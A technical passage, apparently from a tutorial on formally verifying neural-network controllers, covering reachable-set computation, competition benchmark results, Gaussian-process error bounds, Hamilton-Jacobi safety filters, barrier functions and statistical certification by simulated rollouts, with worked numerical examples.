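The calculation above replaced sin(u) by u. A Taylor model makes this rigorous by pairing a polynomial with an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. When u is between −0.04 and 0.04, sin(u) differs from u by at most 0.04³/6, or about 0.00001. At 20 m/s this error adds 0.2 millimetres to each side of the set.

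Most plant equations have no closed-form solution, so the tool has to construct the polynomial and its error interval together. Shen and Chou (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*. The tool integrates the equations repeatedly to get a polynomial, guesses an error interval, and then applies the integral once more to the polynomial plus the interval. If the resulting error fits inside the guessed interval, the guess is valid. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the interval and tries again.

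For the equation dx/dt = −x, with a start x₀ in [−1, 1] and a step of 0.1 seconds, the polynomial x₀(1 − t) is a reasonable first approximation. With a guessed error of ±0.01, the integral gives an error of at most 0.1²/2 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.006. This is within the guessed range, so 0.006 is a proven bound. The true error is about 0.005.

Any model error w enters at this stage too, as one more interval in the equations, and so widens the set at every step.

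### How the sets grow, and how splitting helps

The lane-keeping example shows what happens over several steps. The table lists the largest possible offset in metres:

| Time | Exact | Linear relaxation | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 s | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 s | 0.04 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| 3 s | 0.008 | 0.064 | 5.8 |

Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, so the errors multiply. With linear relaxation, the overestimate is a factor of 2 after one second and 8 after three. With interval arithmetic, the enclosure after three seconds includes positions off the road, although the car is actually within a centimetre of the lane's centre.

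With two or more states, the shape of the enclosure causes further loss of precision. If the plant turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result has twice the square's area. If each new box is enclosed in this way after every turn, then after eight turns the true set is back where it started, but the box has 256 times its area. Zonotopes reduce this growth, which is called the wrapping effect. A zonotope is the set of all points c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₖgₖ, where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each ε ranges from −1 to 1. A rotation only rotates c and the g's, so the enclosure stays exact. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the ε's and so can follow curved sets.

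Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured the effect in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They computed the states from which a network-driven rover can hit an obstacle, once on a fine grid and once with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets of states and encloses them in boxes at each step. NNV's result was 1.9 times as large as the grid's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The grid had 100 points in each of three dimensions, or a million in total. A 12-state aircraft would need 10²⁴ points at the same resolution, so set propagation is often the only practical method of the two for larger systems.

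The standard remedy is to split the starting set and treat each piece separately. Cutting the lane-keeping example at x = 0 leaves one neuron always off and the other always on in each half. Both neurons are then exactly linear, so the two halves together give the exact answer, [−0.2, 0.2]. Interval arithmetic improves more slowly. Splitting the set into twenty pieces of 0.1 metres each reduces its bound after one second from 1.8 to 0.28.

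Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, since halving each of 12 dimensions produces 4,096 pieces. α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor and splits again only where the bound is still inconclusive. A common rule is to split along the dimension where the piece's width times the bound's slope is largest.

On a simulated quadrotor, Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, reduced the average volume of its sets from 91.9 to 27.6 by splitting into eight, while computing time rose only from 2 to 5 milliseconds. With a network controller, the median volume was 1.9 times that of a cloud of simulated states at the basic horizon. At five times that horizon, the ratio was 18.6 without splitting and 6.2 with it. These ratios overstate how much larger the computed sets are than the true reachable sets, because the simulated cloud is smaller than the true set. But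 they also leave out every run in which the computed set became infinite, which was 42 per cent of runs without splitting and 24 per cent with it.

### What the tools verified in 2026

In the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. One tool, CORA, uses polynomial zonotopes throughout. CROWN-Reach bounds the network by linear relaxation and the plant with Taylor models. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with ordinary zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

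The systems are small. They have between 2 and 12 states, and the networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives the results of three tools on ten of the benchmarks. (The other two, a car behind a braking car and a pilot who follows collision warnings, belong with the treatment of other people.)

| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
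| Single pendulum | 2 | verified, 4 s | verified, 0.6 s | verified, 4 s |
| Simple car ("unicycle") | 4 | verified, 8 s | verified, 11 s | verified, 7 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | verified, 9 s | verified, 3 s | verified, 66 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | falsified | falsified | falsified |
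| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | verified for a smaller start, 227 s | unknown | no result |
| Satellite attitude | 6 | verified, 5 s | verified, 3 s | verified, 7 s |
| Airplane | 12 | falsified | falsified | falsified |
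| Quadrotor | 12 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown |

Across all variants of the 12 benchmarks, CORA verified 14, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. Wherever one of these three tools verified a system, the others either verified it too or reached no verdict. The results are almost the same as in 2025, when the competition used the same benchmarks. Speed changed the most, with JuliaReach taking 14 minutes on the double pendulum, down from 40.

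Despite its name, the double pendulum's "more robust" controller violates its limits when the pendulum starts at the corner of the starting set where all four states equal 1.3. Those limits are tighter than the ones for the "less robust" controller, so the two verdicts cannot be used to rank the controllers.

In the quadrotor benchmark, a network with three layers of 64 neurons must bring the aircraft to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. Position and velocity may each start anywhere within 0.4 of zero in every direction. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach's enclosure was too loose to prove this, although simulations suggested that the controller works. JuliaReach succeeded when the starting range shrank from ±0.4 to ±0.004. That proof covers one trillionth of the original volume,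 because each of the six uncertain states has a range a hundred times narrower.

A reader can detect such a result only by comparing the verified starting set with the one the application needs. The same applies to CartPole, the pole-balancing problem whose starting set CORA's developers had to shrink. The CartPole network gives a new command every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run requires 500 network evaluations, each of which can add to the overestimate. Sasaki and colleagues suspect this is why most tools failed.

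Verification of the docking benchmark fails in a different way. A spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 metres away along each axis, and its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer. CORA's enclosure grows uncontrollably during the 40-second run. Sasaki and colleagues say the benchmark remains unsolved because the speed limit is nonlinear. That can only be part of the explanation, because the speed limit does not affect how CORA's enclosure grows. JuliaReach halved the range of starting velocities and was then able to prove that the spacecraft stays below the limit.

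When the computed reachable set grows rapidly, the cause may be a loose enclosure or an unstable closed loop. Splitting the starting set or shortening the time step can help show which. If the computed set then shrinks sharply, the loose enclosure caused the growth.

### The model behind the verdict

The unicycle is the only one of the 12 benchmarks whose plant equations include a disturbance, an acceleration error of at most 0.0001. Over the ten-second run, this error can change the speed by at most 0.001 and the distance travelled by about 0.005, which is close to negligible for a target region 1.2 wide in one direction and 0.4 in the other. The proofs for the other benchmarks assume that the physical model is exactly right, so the quadrotor proof does not cover a quadrotor with a slightly heavier battery.

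Tools model even this tiny error differently. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so its proof covers a steady push but not one that changes direction during the run.

Timing is another part of the model. In the benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. immrax cannot represent this and assumes that the network reacts continuously. For the single pendulum, where the other three tools verified the controller, immrax found a run that misses the required range. Both verdicts can be right, because they are about different closed loops. (immrax's result for satellite attitude is unclear, as the table of results lists it as falsified and the accompanying text as verified.)

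The state may also be uncertain. The competition's controllers receive its exact value, but a real controller has to estimate it from cameras or other sensors. Lin and colleagues include the estimation error e by modelling the controller's input as x + e instead of x and substituting the controller's output into the plant's equation. The next state then depends only on x and e, so e can take the place of the disturbance w.

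Lin and colleagues applied this method to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s along a runway whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. To bound the network's errors, they ran it on simulated test images and chose limits wide enough to contain a given share of the errors. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline, the method proved that it stays on the runway for 20 seconds when the limits cover up to 99.68 per cent of the errors. When they cover 99.7 per cent, the worst allowed errors steer the aircraft off the runway, although other settings of the steering formula remain safe.

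The percentage applies to individual images and is not the probability that a taxiing aircraft stays safe. At ten images a second, a run produces 200 images. If their errors were independent, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one fell outside the limits. Errors in successive images are usually related, and a single bad estimate need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies once an error exceeds the limits. The test images also came from a flight simulator, which may not reproduce rain on the lens.

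The same study includes a rover whose position estimate gets worse by 0.1 metres per second in each direction while its headlights are off. A neural network controls the rover, and α,β-CROWN bounds the network's commands over every position estimate possible at each grid point. Lin and colleagues used the result to derive how long the rover can safely drive in the dark before it has to switch the lights on.

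### Training a network that is easier to verify

The two controllers in the navigation benchmark have the same size, two layers of 64 neurons, and steer the same robot from the same starting set, but they were trained differently. The ordinary controller learned from individual states, while the other learned from whole sets of states, with each update based on everything the network might do across a set. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. The competition did not compare how well the two drive, so it is unknown whether the controller trained on sets drives worse.

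DiffReach extends this idea to the dynamics. Every operation in its reachability calculation is differentiable, so a training program can compute how a small change in each weight would change the size of the reachable set. The training objective is then

prediction or tracking error + λ · log(1 + total width of the reachable sets)

where λ sets how much a narrow set is worth. In Shen and Chou's experiments on a quadrotor and on pushing a T-shaped block, networks trained this way performed only slightly worse than ordinary ones, with much narrower sets. Li and colleagues report a similar gain for a two-dimensional quadrotor, where training on the verifier's own bounds produced a controller that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

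The calculation is fast enough to use while a robot is moving. A robot arm that pushed the block replanned about ten times a second, using reachable sets each time. In simulation, DiffReach computed reachable sets for six coupled quadrotors, a system with 72 state variables, in 0.2 seconds. In the position dimensions, its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of simulated states.

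These guarantees hold for the learned dynamics but not necessarily for the real block. If friction differs from what the network learned, the block can leave the computed set on the first push. Shen and Chou suggest adding a calibrated bound on the model's error but did not include one in these experiments. Penalising wide sets cannot replace such a bound, because a model can have narrow reachable sets and still be wrong.

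### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable-set proof holds only up to its time horizon. Proving that a set is invariant removes this limit and avoids accumulated error, because the verifier only has to check that no single step from inside the set leads out of it.

Li and colleagues give a version for bounded disturbances. It uses a function V that measures how far the system is from where it should be, and assumes that V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(state) + |w| for some κ between 0 and 1, where w is the disturbance. If |w| never exceeds ν and V starts at or below ρ = ν/κ, then V never exceeds ρ, because after each step it is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ.

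For the lane-keeping car, let V be the size of the offset, and suppose gusts can shift the car by up to 0.1 metres per second. The offset shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, so κ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A car that starts within 12.5 centimetres of the centre therefore always stays within that distance. A verifier that uses only the linear relaxation has to take κ = 0.6, and the smallest bound it can prove is 16.7 centimetres.

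α,β-CROWN checks such conditions numerically, over boxes of states and disturbances. The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives them by logical deduction instead. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) use it to prove that a car on a motorway never hits another car. Their model is a loop. The other car chooses any acceleration within its limits, the controlled car chooses one that passes a safety test, both cars move for at most T seconds, and the loop starts again.

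When the controlled car is behind, the invariant says that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching:

x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B)

Here x_e and v_e are the position and speed of the controlled car, and x_o and v_o are the position and speed of the other car. L is the length of a car, b is the deceleration the controlled car can always achieve, and B is the other car's maximum deceleration. If both travel at 25 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the controlled car needs 62.5 metres to stop and the other needs 39.1 metres, so the gap between their bumpers must exceed 23.4 metres.

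The controller may also have to wait up to T seconds before it can react. To choose an acceleration a of zero or more, it needs an additional gap of

(1 + a/b) · (v_e · T + a · T²/2)

With T = 0.5 seconds, holding speed requires a total gap of 35.9 metres, and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 41.3 metres. If the gap is too short for the chosen action, the model makes the car brake.

The proof is by induction. The invariant holds at the start, each pass through the loop preserves it, and it rules out a collision. KeYmaera X proves this with symbols in place of numbers, so one proof covers every car length, reaction time and braking strength that satisfies the stated inequalities. This part of the proof takes about 21,000 steps, which the program checks in 15 seconds. Here people did the hard part, which is finding the invariant.

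The proof holds for an unlimited time horizon, but it depends on assumptions about other traffic. The road is a single straight lane, so nobody cuts in, and the lane change described at the start is outside the model. No car reverses, exceeds the speed limit V, brakes harder than B or accelerates beyond a fixed maximum. Within those limits, the other driver may do anything at any moment. The model has only one other car, either in front or behind, so the proof does not cover a driver who brakes ahead while another closes in from the rear. The neural network also receives data on three more cars. To check the network, Prebet and colleagues assume that each of these is faster than the car behind it, which excludes a queue of braking cars further ahead.

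### When simulation stands in for proof

The safety test from the proof applies to any controller, including a neural network. Prebet and colleagues used a program to search all states inside the invariant for those where the network picks a forbidden action. Their first network, trained in a standard driving simulator, had 14,917 regions of such states. Cars ahead rarely brake hard in the simulator, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs in which the car ahead braked hard. From the same starting states, a safety filter based on the proof prevented every crash.

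They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where cars often made emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but none of those runs had started in the 11,059 regions where the exhaustive search found forbidden actions. Simulations started from one state in each region produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked.

More random runs may still miss unsafe states. Lin and colleagues simulated a conventional controller for their rover 10,000 times from every point of the grid, with random estimation errors. The estimated set of unsafe states had settled after a tenth of the runs, yet it missed many states from which the worst sequence of errors leads to a collision. Those sequences push consistently in one direction, which random errors rarely do because they tend to cancel out. A stable estimate therefore shows that more runs of the same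 kind would add little, but it can still miss rare sequences that lead to collisions.

Simulations can also produce crashes that would not happen. In 221 of the simulations that Prebet and colleagues started from the second network's problem states, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which their proof rules out. The simulator's time steps were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer ones. A larger discrepancy was that the simulator's default "brake" command lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s speeds up to 15 m/s when told to brake. The proof assumes that braking slows the car down, so it does not apply to a controller that uses this command.

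## Learned dynamics: bounding the error from data and finding a safe set

Shen and Chou's reachable sets for the pushed block lacked a bound on the learned model's error. To get such a bound, an engineer can run the plant, measure how far it departs from the model, and infer how large the error may be in unmeasured states. The resulting bound, W(x), is narrow where there are many measurements and wide where there are few. The engineer can then use W(x) to compute the safe set and let a learned controller act without restriction inside it.

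### From measurements to a disturbance set

Suppose a model predicts how hard a car brakes at each speed. In a test at 10 m/s, the car brakes 0.8 m/s² less than predicted. To estimate the shortfall w at other speeds, engineers often use a Gaussian process. This treats the unknown error as a random function whose values at any finite number of states have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the errors at two states x and x′. A common choice is

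k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where s is the typical size of the error before any data arrive and ℓ is the distance over which errors stay similar. After one measurement y at state x₁, with noise of variance σ², the prediction at any other state x is

mean = k(x, x₁) · y / (s² + σ²)

spread = √( s² − k(x, x₁)² / (s² + σ²) )

The spread is a standard deviation. For many measurements, the formulas have the same form with matrices in place of numbers. With s = 1 m/s², ℓ = 5 m/s and σ = 0.1 m/s², the single braking test gives these predictions, in m/s²:

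| Speed | Mean | Spread | Mean ± 2 spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.59 to 0.99 |
| 15 m/s | 0.48 | 0.80 | −1.11 to 2.07 |
| 25 m/s | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 to 2.01 |

The intervals in the last column can serve as the disturbance set W(x). At 25 m/s, the test barely affects the interval, which depends almost entirely on the engineer's initial choice of s.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) bounds the model's error by fitting a Gaussian process to the differences between measured and predicted acceleration. At each state, the bound is the interval that contains the error with 95 per cent probability, which is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the error has two independent components, each needs a 97.5 per cent interval, and the multiplier rises to 2.24.

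The percentage applies to each state separately, as with the taxiing aircraft's camera images, but a safety proof for a whole run requires the intervals to be correct at many states at once.

### When the bound is a guarantee

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove a bound of this stronger kind. With probability at least 1 − p, the true error differs from the mean by at most a multiple of the spread, at every state and after any number of measurements. The multiplier is

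B + R · √( log det(K + λI) − 2 log p )

K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured states, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process model, which must be at least 1 for this form of the formula. The measurement noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.

B is an upper limit on the norm of the true error function. The norm grows with the function's size and with how fast it varies compared with the kernel. In the braking example, a smooth bump 2 m/s² high with the same shape as the kernel has a norm of 2. A jump, such as the loss of grip at the edge of an ice patch, has no finite norm, because this kernel can only produce smooth functions.

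The measurements affect the multiplier only through K. The engineer must know B, R and the kernel, including ℓ, beforehand. Fisac and colleagues instead refit s and ℓ to each new batch of data, which the theorem does not cover.

B matters most where data are scarce. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) splits the bound into a part due to missing data and a part due to noise. If the noise in the braking test never exceeds 0.1 m/s², the mean at 15 m/s is wrong by at most 0.80 · B + 0.06. This limit is 1.66 m/s² if B is 2 and 3.26 m/s² if B is 4. The measured shortfall of 0.8 is compatible with both values of B. The paper's theorems also cover correlated and heavy-tailed noise, but B must still be known.

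Finding B is an open problem. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), engineers cannot currently derive it from what they usually know about a plant. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a survey, adds that it is unclear how to check an assumed value against data. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from samples, but only for functions that can be evaluated safely and without noise. This suits approximating a slow controller that already exists on a computer, but not testing an unfamiliar aircraft. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the full Gaussian process with a faster approximation and adds a term for the approximation error, but it still needs B.

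Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) points out that data alone cannot bound the worst-case error, because a function can take any value between two measured points.

Many researchers simply set the multiplier to 2, 3 or 4. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tests a multiplier of 2 on 100 random functions with a known norm of 10. For each function, the experimenters drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set. On average, part of the true function lay outside the band of two spreads in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band was far less reliable for some functions than for others.

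They also ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trial and error and is supposed to try only safe settings. With a fixed multiplier, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The test was demanding, because the safety threshold was only slightly below the function's average value. But the kernel was correct and the noise was normally distributed, and engineers usually can't count on both.

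Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe recommend the simpler assumption that the error changes from one state to the next at no more than a limited rate, L. Suppose the braking shortfall changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, and measurements are accurate to within 0.1 m/s². If the measured shortfall is 0.8 m/s² at 10 m/s, the true shortfall at 15 m/s is between −0.3 and 1.9 m/s². This bound is certain if L and the noise limit are right, and knowledge of tyres and brakes can justify a value for L more easily than one for B. The interval also widens with distance from the data, reaching ±3.1 m/s² at 25 m/s, while the Gaussian process never gives more than about ±2 m/s². Estimating L from tests on the plant is risky, though, because the tests also have to be safe.

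### Safety as a game

Once W(x) is fixed, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can find the safe set. It treats safety as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the disturbance then responds with the most harmful error allowed. In discrete time, the equation is

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

- x is the present state, and f(x, u, w) is the next one.
- g(x) is the safety margin, which is negative if x is a failure state.
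- u ranges over the actions available to the controller.
- w ranges over the errors in W(x).
- V(x) is the value of the game, the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onwards if the controller plays its best and the disturbance its worst.

The outer minimum is there because the smallest margin is either the present one or a later one. The safe set is all states with V(x) ≥ 0.

V appears on both sides, so a program solves the equation by repetition. It starts with V = g and keeps replacing V with the right-hand side until nothing changes. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind a slower vehicle, closing at 12 m/s, and can brake at 6 m/s². The margin is the gap in metres, and each step lasts one second. The table shows V for this starting state when the model overestimates the braking by up to 2 or 4 m/s²:

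| Repetitions | Error up to 2 m/s² | Error up to 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −7 |
| 4 | 2 | −12 |
| 5 | 2 | −15 |
| 6 | 2 | −16 |

In the middle column, the closing speed drops by 4 m/s every second. The gap shrinks by 10, 6 and 2 metres and the gap then holds at 2 metres, so the start is safe. In the right-hand column, the closing speed drops by only 2 m/s every second, and the car would need another 16 metres.

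For this example, V also has a formula. If the error can take away up to m of the braking, the car slows at 6 − m in the worst case, and the gap it needs is v²/(2(6 − m)), where v is the closing speed. At 12 m/s:

| Largest model error | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 12 m |
| 2 m/s² | 18 m |
| 4 m/s² | 36 m |
| 5 m/s² | 72 m |
| 6 m/s² | no gap is enough |

The required gap grows faster and faster as the error approaches the braking capacity, so it can depend heavily on the multiplier chosen for a Gaussian process. If the mean error is zero and the spread is 1 m/s² at all speeds, raising the multiplier from 2 to 4 increases the gap from 18 to 36 metres.

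The system can be kept safe even if W(x) is wrong at some states. Fisac and colleagues prove that if, for some c of zero or more, the true error lies within W(x) at every state where V(x) = c, the computed safe action keeps V from ever dropping below c. Because the state changes continuously, the system would have to pass through one of these states to get lower, and there the safe action prevents V from falling. But nobody knows in advance for which c, if any, the bound is right.

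### The filter, and a quadrotor near the floor

The safety filter that Fisac and colleagues built from V lets the learned action through as long as V(x) is positive. When V(x) reaches zero, the filter applies the action that maximises V against the worst error. In the car example with an error of up to 2 m/s², the learned controller can do anything while the gap exceeds 18 metres at 12 m/s. At 18 metres, the filter brakes fully. (A controller that acts in discrete steps has to check the next state instead of the present one, or it may notice the boundary too late.)

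They tested this on quadrotors that learned to follow a height profile indoors. The model had two states, height and vertical speed, and w stood for any vertical acceleration the model left out. The aircraft had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

In the first flight, the learned controller began with all its weights at zero and the filter used a fixed error bound of ±1.5 m/s². The quadrotor immediately fell. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor came to a hover just above the floor. For a while, the filter repeatedly overrode the controller, which slowed learning because the controller could not observe the results of its own commands. After about a minute, the quadrotor roughly followed the profile, including the low parts at 0.1 metres, and it never hit the floor.

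In the second flight, the filter replaced the fixed bound with one from a Gaussian process after 10 seconds of data. This bound was too narrow, so the safe set computed from it was too large. A further check prevented a crash. As new measurements arrived, the program recomputed the probability that the error at the current state lay within W(x), and applied the safe action whenever this probability fell below a threshold. This kept the quadrotor from descending. After 20 seconds of data, the program computed a better bound, and the new safe set was between the first two in size.

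The third test used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan that blew across the flight path, most strongly near the floor. With the check, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air. Without the check, it hit the floor repeatedly, even though the filter was working as designed.

The check helped in both flights, but it gives only a local guarantee, that V will probably not fall at the present moment. A guarantee for the whole flight would need the joint probability that the bound is right at all states where V equals some value c, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states together. The check also needs a few measurements before it reacts, so a disturbance that starts suddenly at full strength may leave no time to retreat. The fan's effect grew gradually as the aircraft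 descended, which allowed time for those measurements.

### Barrier functions

Solving the game means computing V at every state. A barrier function is a certificate that an engineer can propose and then check without doing this. It is a function h that is negative at every failure state. For some constant γ > 0, every state with h(x) ≥ 0 must have an action u such that

∇h(x) · f(x, u, w) ≥ −γ · h(x) for every w in W(x)

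This is the robust form of the condition in continuous time, where f gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. The left side is the rate at which h changes. When h is large, it may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall under any allowed error, so a system that starts with h ≥ 0 and always takes an action that satisfies the condition keeps h ≥ 0.

For the closing car, try h = gap − 3v, which demands a gap of three seconds at the present closing speed. The gap shrinks at rate v and the closing speed changes at rate w − u, where u is the braking and w is at most 2 m/s². In the worst case h therefore changes at the rate

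−v + 3 · (u − 2)

With full braking of 6 m/s², this is 12 − v, which is zero or more for every closing speed up to 12 m/s. That one line proves that the three-second rule is safe up to this speed, provided that a separate limit keeps the car from exceeding it. (Once v is zero or less the gap no longer shrinks, and the gap itself can serve as h.)

The proof is simple, but the rule makes the car keep a longer distance. At 12 m/s it requires 36 metres, while the game shows that 18 are enough. Where V is differentiable, it satisfies the barrier condition itself, and it gives the largest possible safe set, which contains any set that another barrier function certifies.

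A filter built from a barrier function picks the action closest to the learned one that satisfies the inequality. In the example, the inequality gives a minimum braking level. With γ = 0.5 per second and a closing speed of 9 m/s, the car must brake at 5 − h/6 or harder:

| Gap | h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 57 m | 30 | none |
| 39 m | 12 | 3 m/s² |
| 27 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

Under the three-second rule, braking increases smoothly as the gap closes. The filter based on V would do nothing until the gap was down to 10.1 metres and would then brake at the full 6 m/s². Passengers would prefer the three-second rule, but it interferes with many safe actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a filter perfect if it always returns a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged, and the three-second rule meets only the first condition.

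Barrier functions combine easily with learned error bounds. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) updates the Gaussian process while the system runs and bounds the remaining error by a multiple of the spread. This bound again requires a known limit on the norm.

Finding h is often the hard part. No general recipe exists for nonlinear plants, and Wu and colleagues describe the construction as a case-by-case analysis. If the error bound is large, there may be no valid h. Lin and colleagues add that the inequality may have no solution at some states, for instance because the required braking exceeds what the brakes can deliver. If the error in the example could reach 3 m/s², the three-second rule would require 7 m/s² of braking at 12 m/s, although the game shows that a gap of 24 metres would still be enough.

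### Beyond the grid

The usual way to solve the game is to store V on a grid of states. With 50 points per dimension and eight bytes per value, five dimensions take 2.5 gigabytes, six take 125 gigabytes and seven take 6.25 terabytes. The program also has to find the best action against the worst error at every grid point in every repetition. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions, and *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) puts it at seven. The quadrotor experiments used only two dimensions.

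A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach, the program that Lin and Bansal use, takes a state and a time as input and returns an estimate of V. During training, it samples states and adjusts the network so that the estimate comes closer to satisfying the game equation there. The computation required depends on how complicated V is rather than on the number of grid points. In their main example, three vehicles must avoid one another. Each vehicle has two position coordinates and a heading, so the state has nine dimensions.

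Other methods use reinforcement learning to train one network to keep the system safe and a second to cause failures. Wu and colleagues trained a safety filter this way for a four-legged robot whose controller receives 62 numbers and outputs 12.

The trained network only approximates V, and it can be positive at states from which the system will fail. The number of such states can't be determined from the training loss, since the average error in the equation may be small even if the error at some states is large. Lin and Bansal therefore run simulations of the controller, called rollouts, from many random starting states that the network classifies as safe, and count the failures.

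### What the rollouts prove

Suppose k of N independent runs end in failure. Choose a small number β, the accepted chance that the sample is misleading. Lin and Bansal's test then finds a failure rate ε for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate is ε. If that probability is at most β, a system with a failure rate of ε or more would rarely produce such a good result. With confidence 1 − β, the true rate is therefore at most ε.

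With no failures, only the term for i = 0 remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For N = 20,000 and β = 10⁻⁵,

ε = 1 − (10⁻⁵)^(1/20,000) ≈ 0.00058

So 20,000 runs without a failure show, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 6 runs in 10,000 fail. They do not show that the failure rate is zero. A few failures do not make the test useless either, as these results for the same N and β show:

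| Failures in 20,000 runs | Observed rate | Certified bound ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.058% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 438 | 2.19% | 2.66% |

The last row is a result from Hu, who tested a filter for a car near a simulated pedestrian. The system has 18 dimensions, some of which describe the car's belief about the pedestrian.

The number of runs needed depends much more on the failure rate to be certified than on the confidence required. For a fixed number of runs with no failures, lowering β from 0.05 to 10⁻⁵ increases the bound less than fourfold, from 0.00015 to 0.00058. But the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε, so certifying a failure rate of one in a million at the same confidence takes 11.5 million runs without a failure.

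The test also lets an engineer lower the failure rate by accepting a smaller safe set, made up only of states where the network's estimate of V exceeds some threshold above zero. In the three-vehicle example, Lin and Bansal could certify 56 per cent of the state space at a safety level of 99.999 per cent, and 81 per cent at 99.974 per cent. For a rocket that has to land without entering no-go zones, no threshold reached 99.99 per cent until they retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs, after which 19 per cent of the space passed.

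The runs that certify a set should be separate from the runs used to choose it. During a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) samples starting states inside a ball, does a rollout from each, shrinks the ball whenever a rollout fails, and stops when a fresh batch passes. The statistical guarantee applies to the last batch tested against a fixed ball. The paper leaves for future work a guarantee for the whole procedure, which can keep trying until a batch happens to pass.

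The result of even a correctly conducted test applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the sample. The failure rate is an average over starting states, and the failures may all lie in one region. In nine dimensions, a box that spans 44 per cent of the range in every dimension fills only 0.06 per cent of the volume, so a system could fail from every state in it and still have a failure rate of about 0.0006. If a vehicle's normal work takes it into this box, its actual failure rate will be much higher. A safety filter makes a higher rate more likely, because it lets the learned controller go right up to the edge of the safe set, where the network's errors matter most.

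The failure rate is also per run. A fleet that starts 10,000 runs a day under the test conditions could average almost six failures a day and still satisfy a bound of 0.00058.

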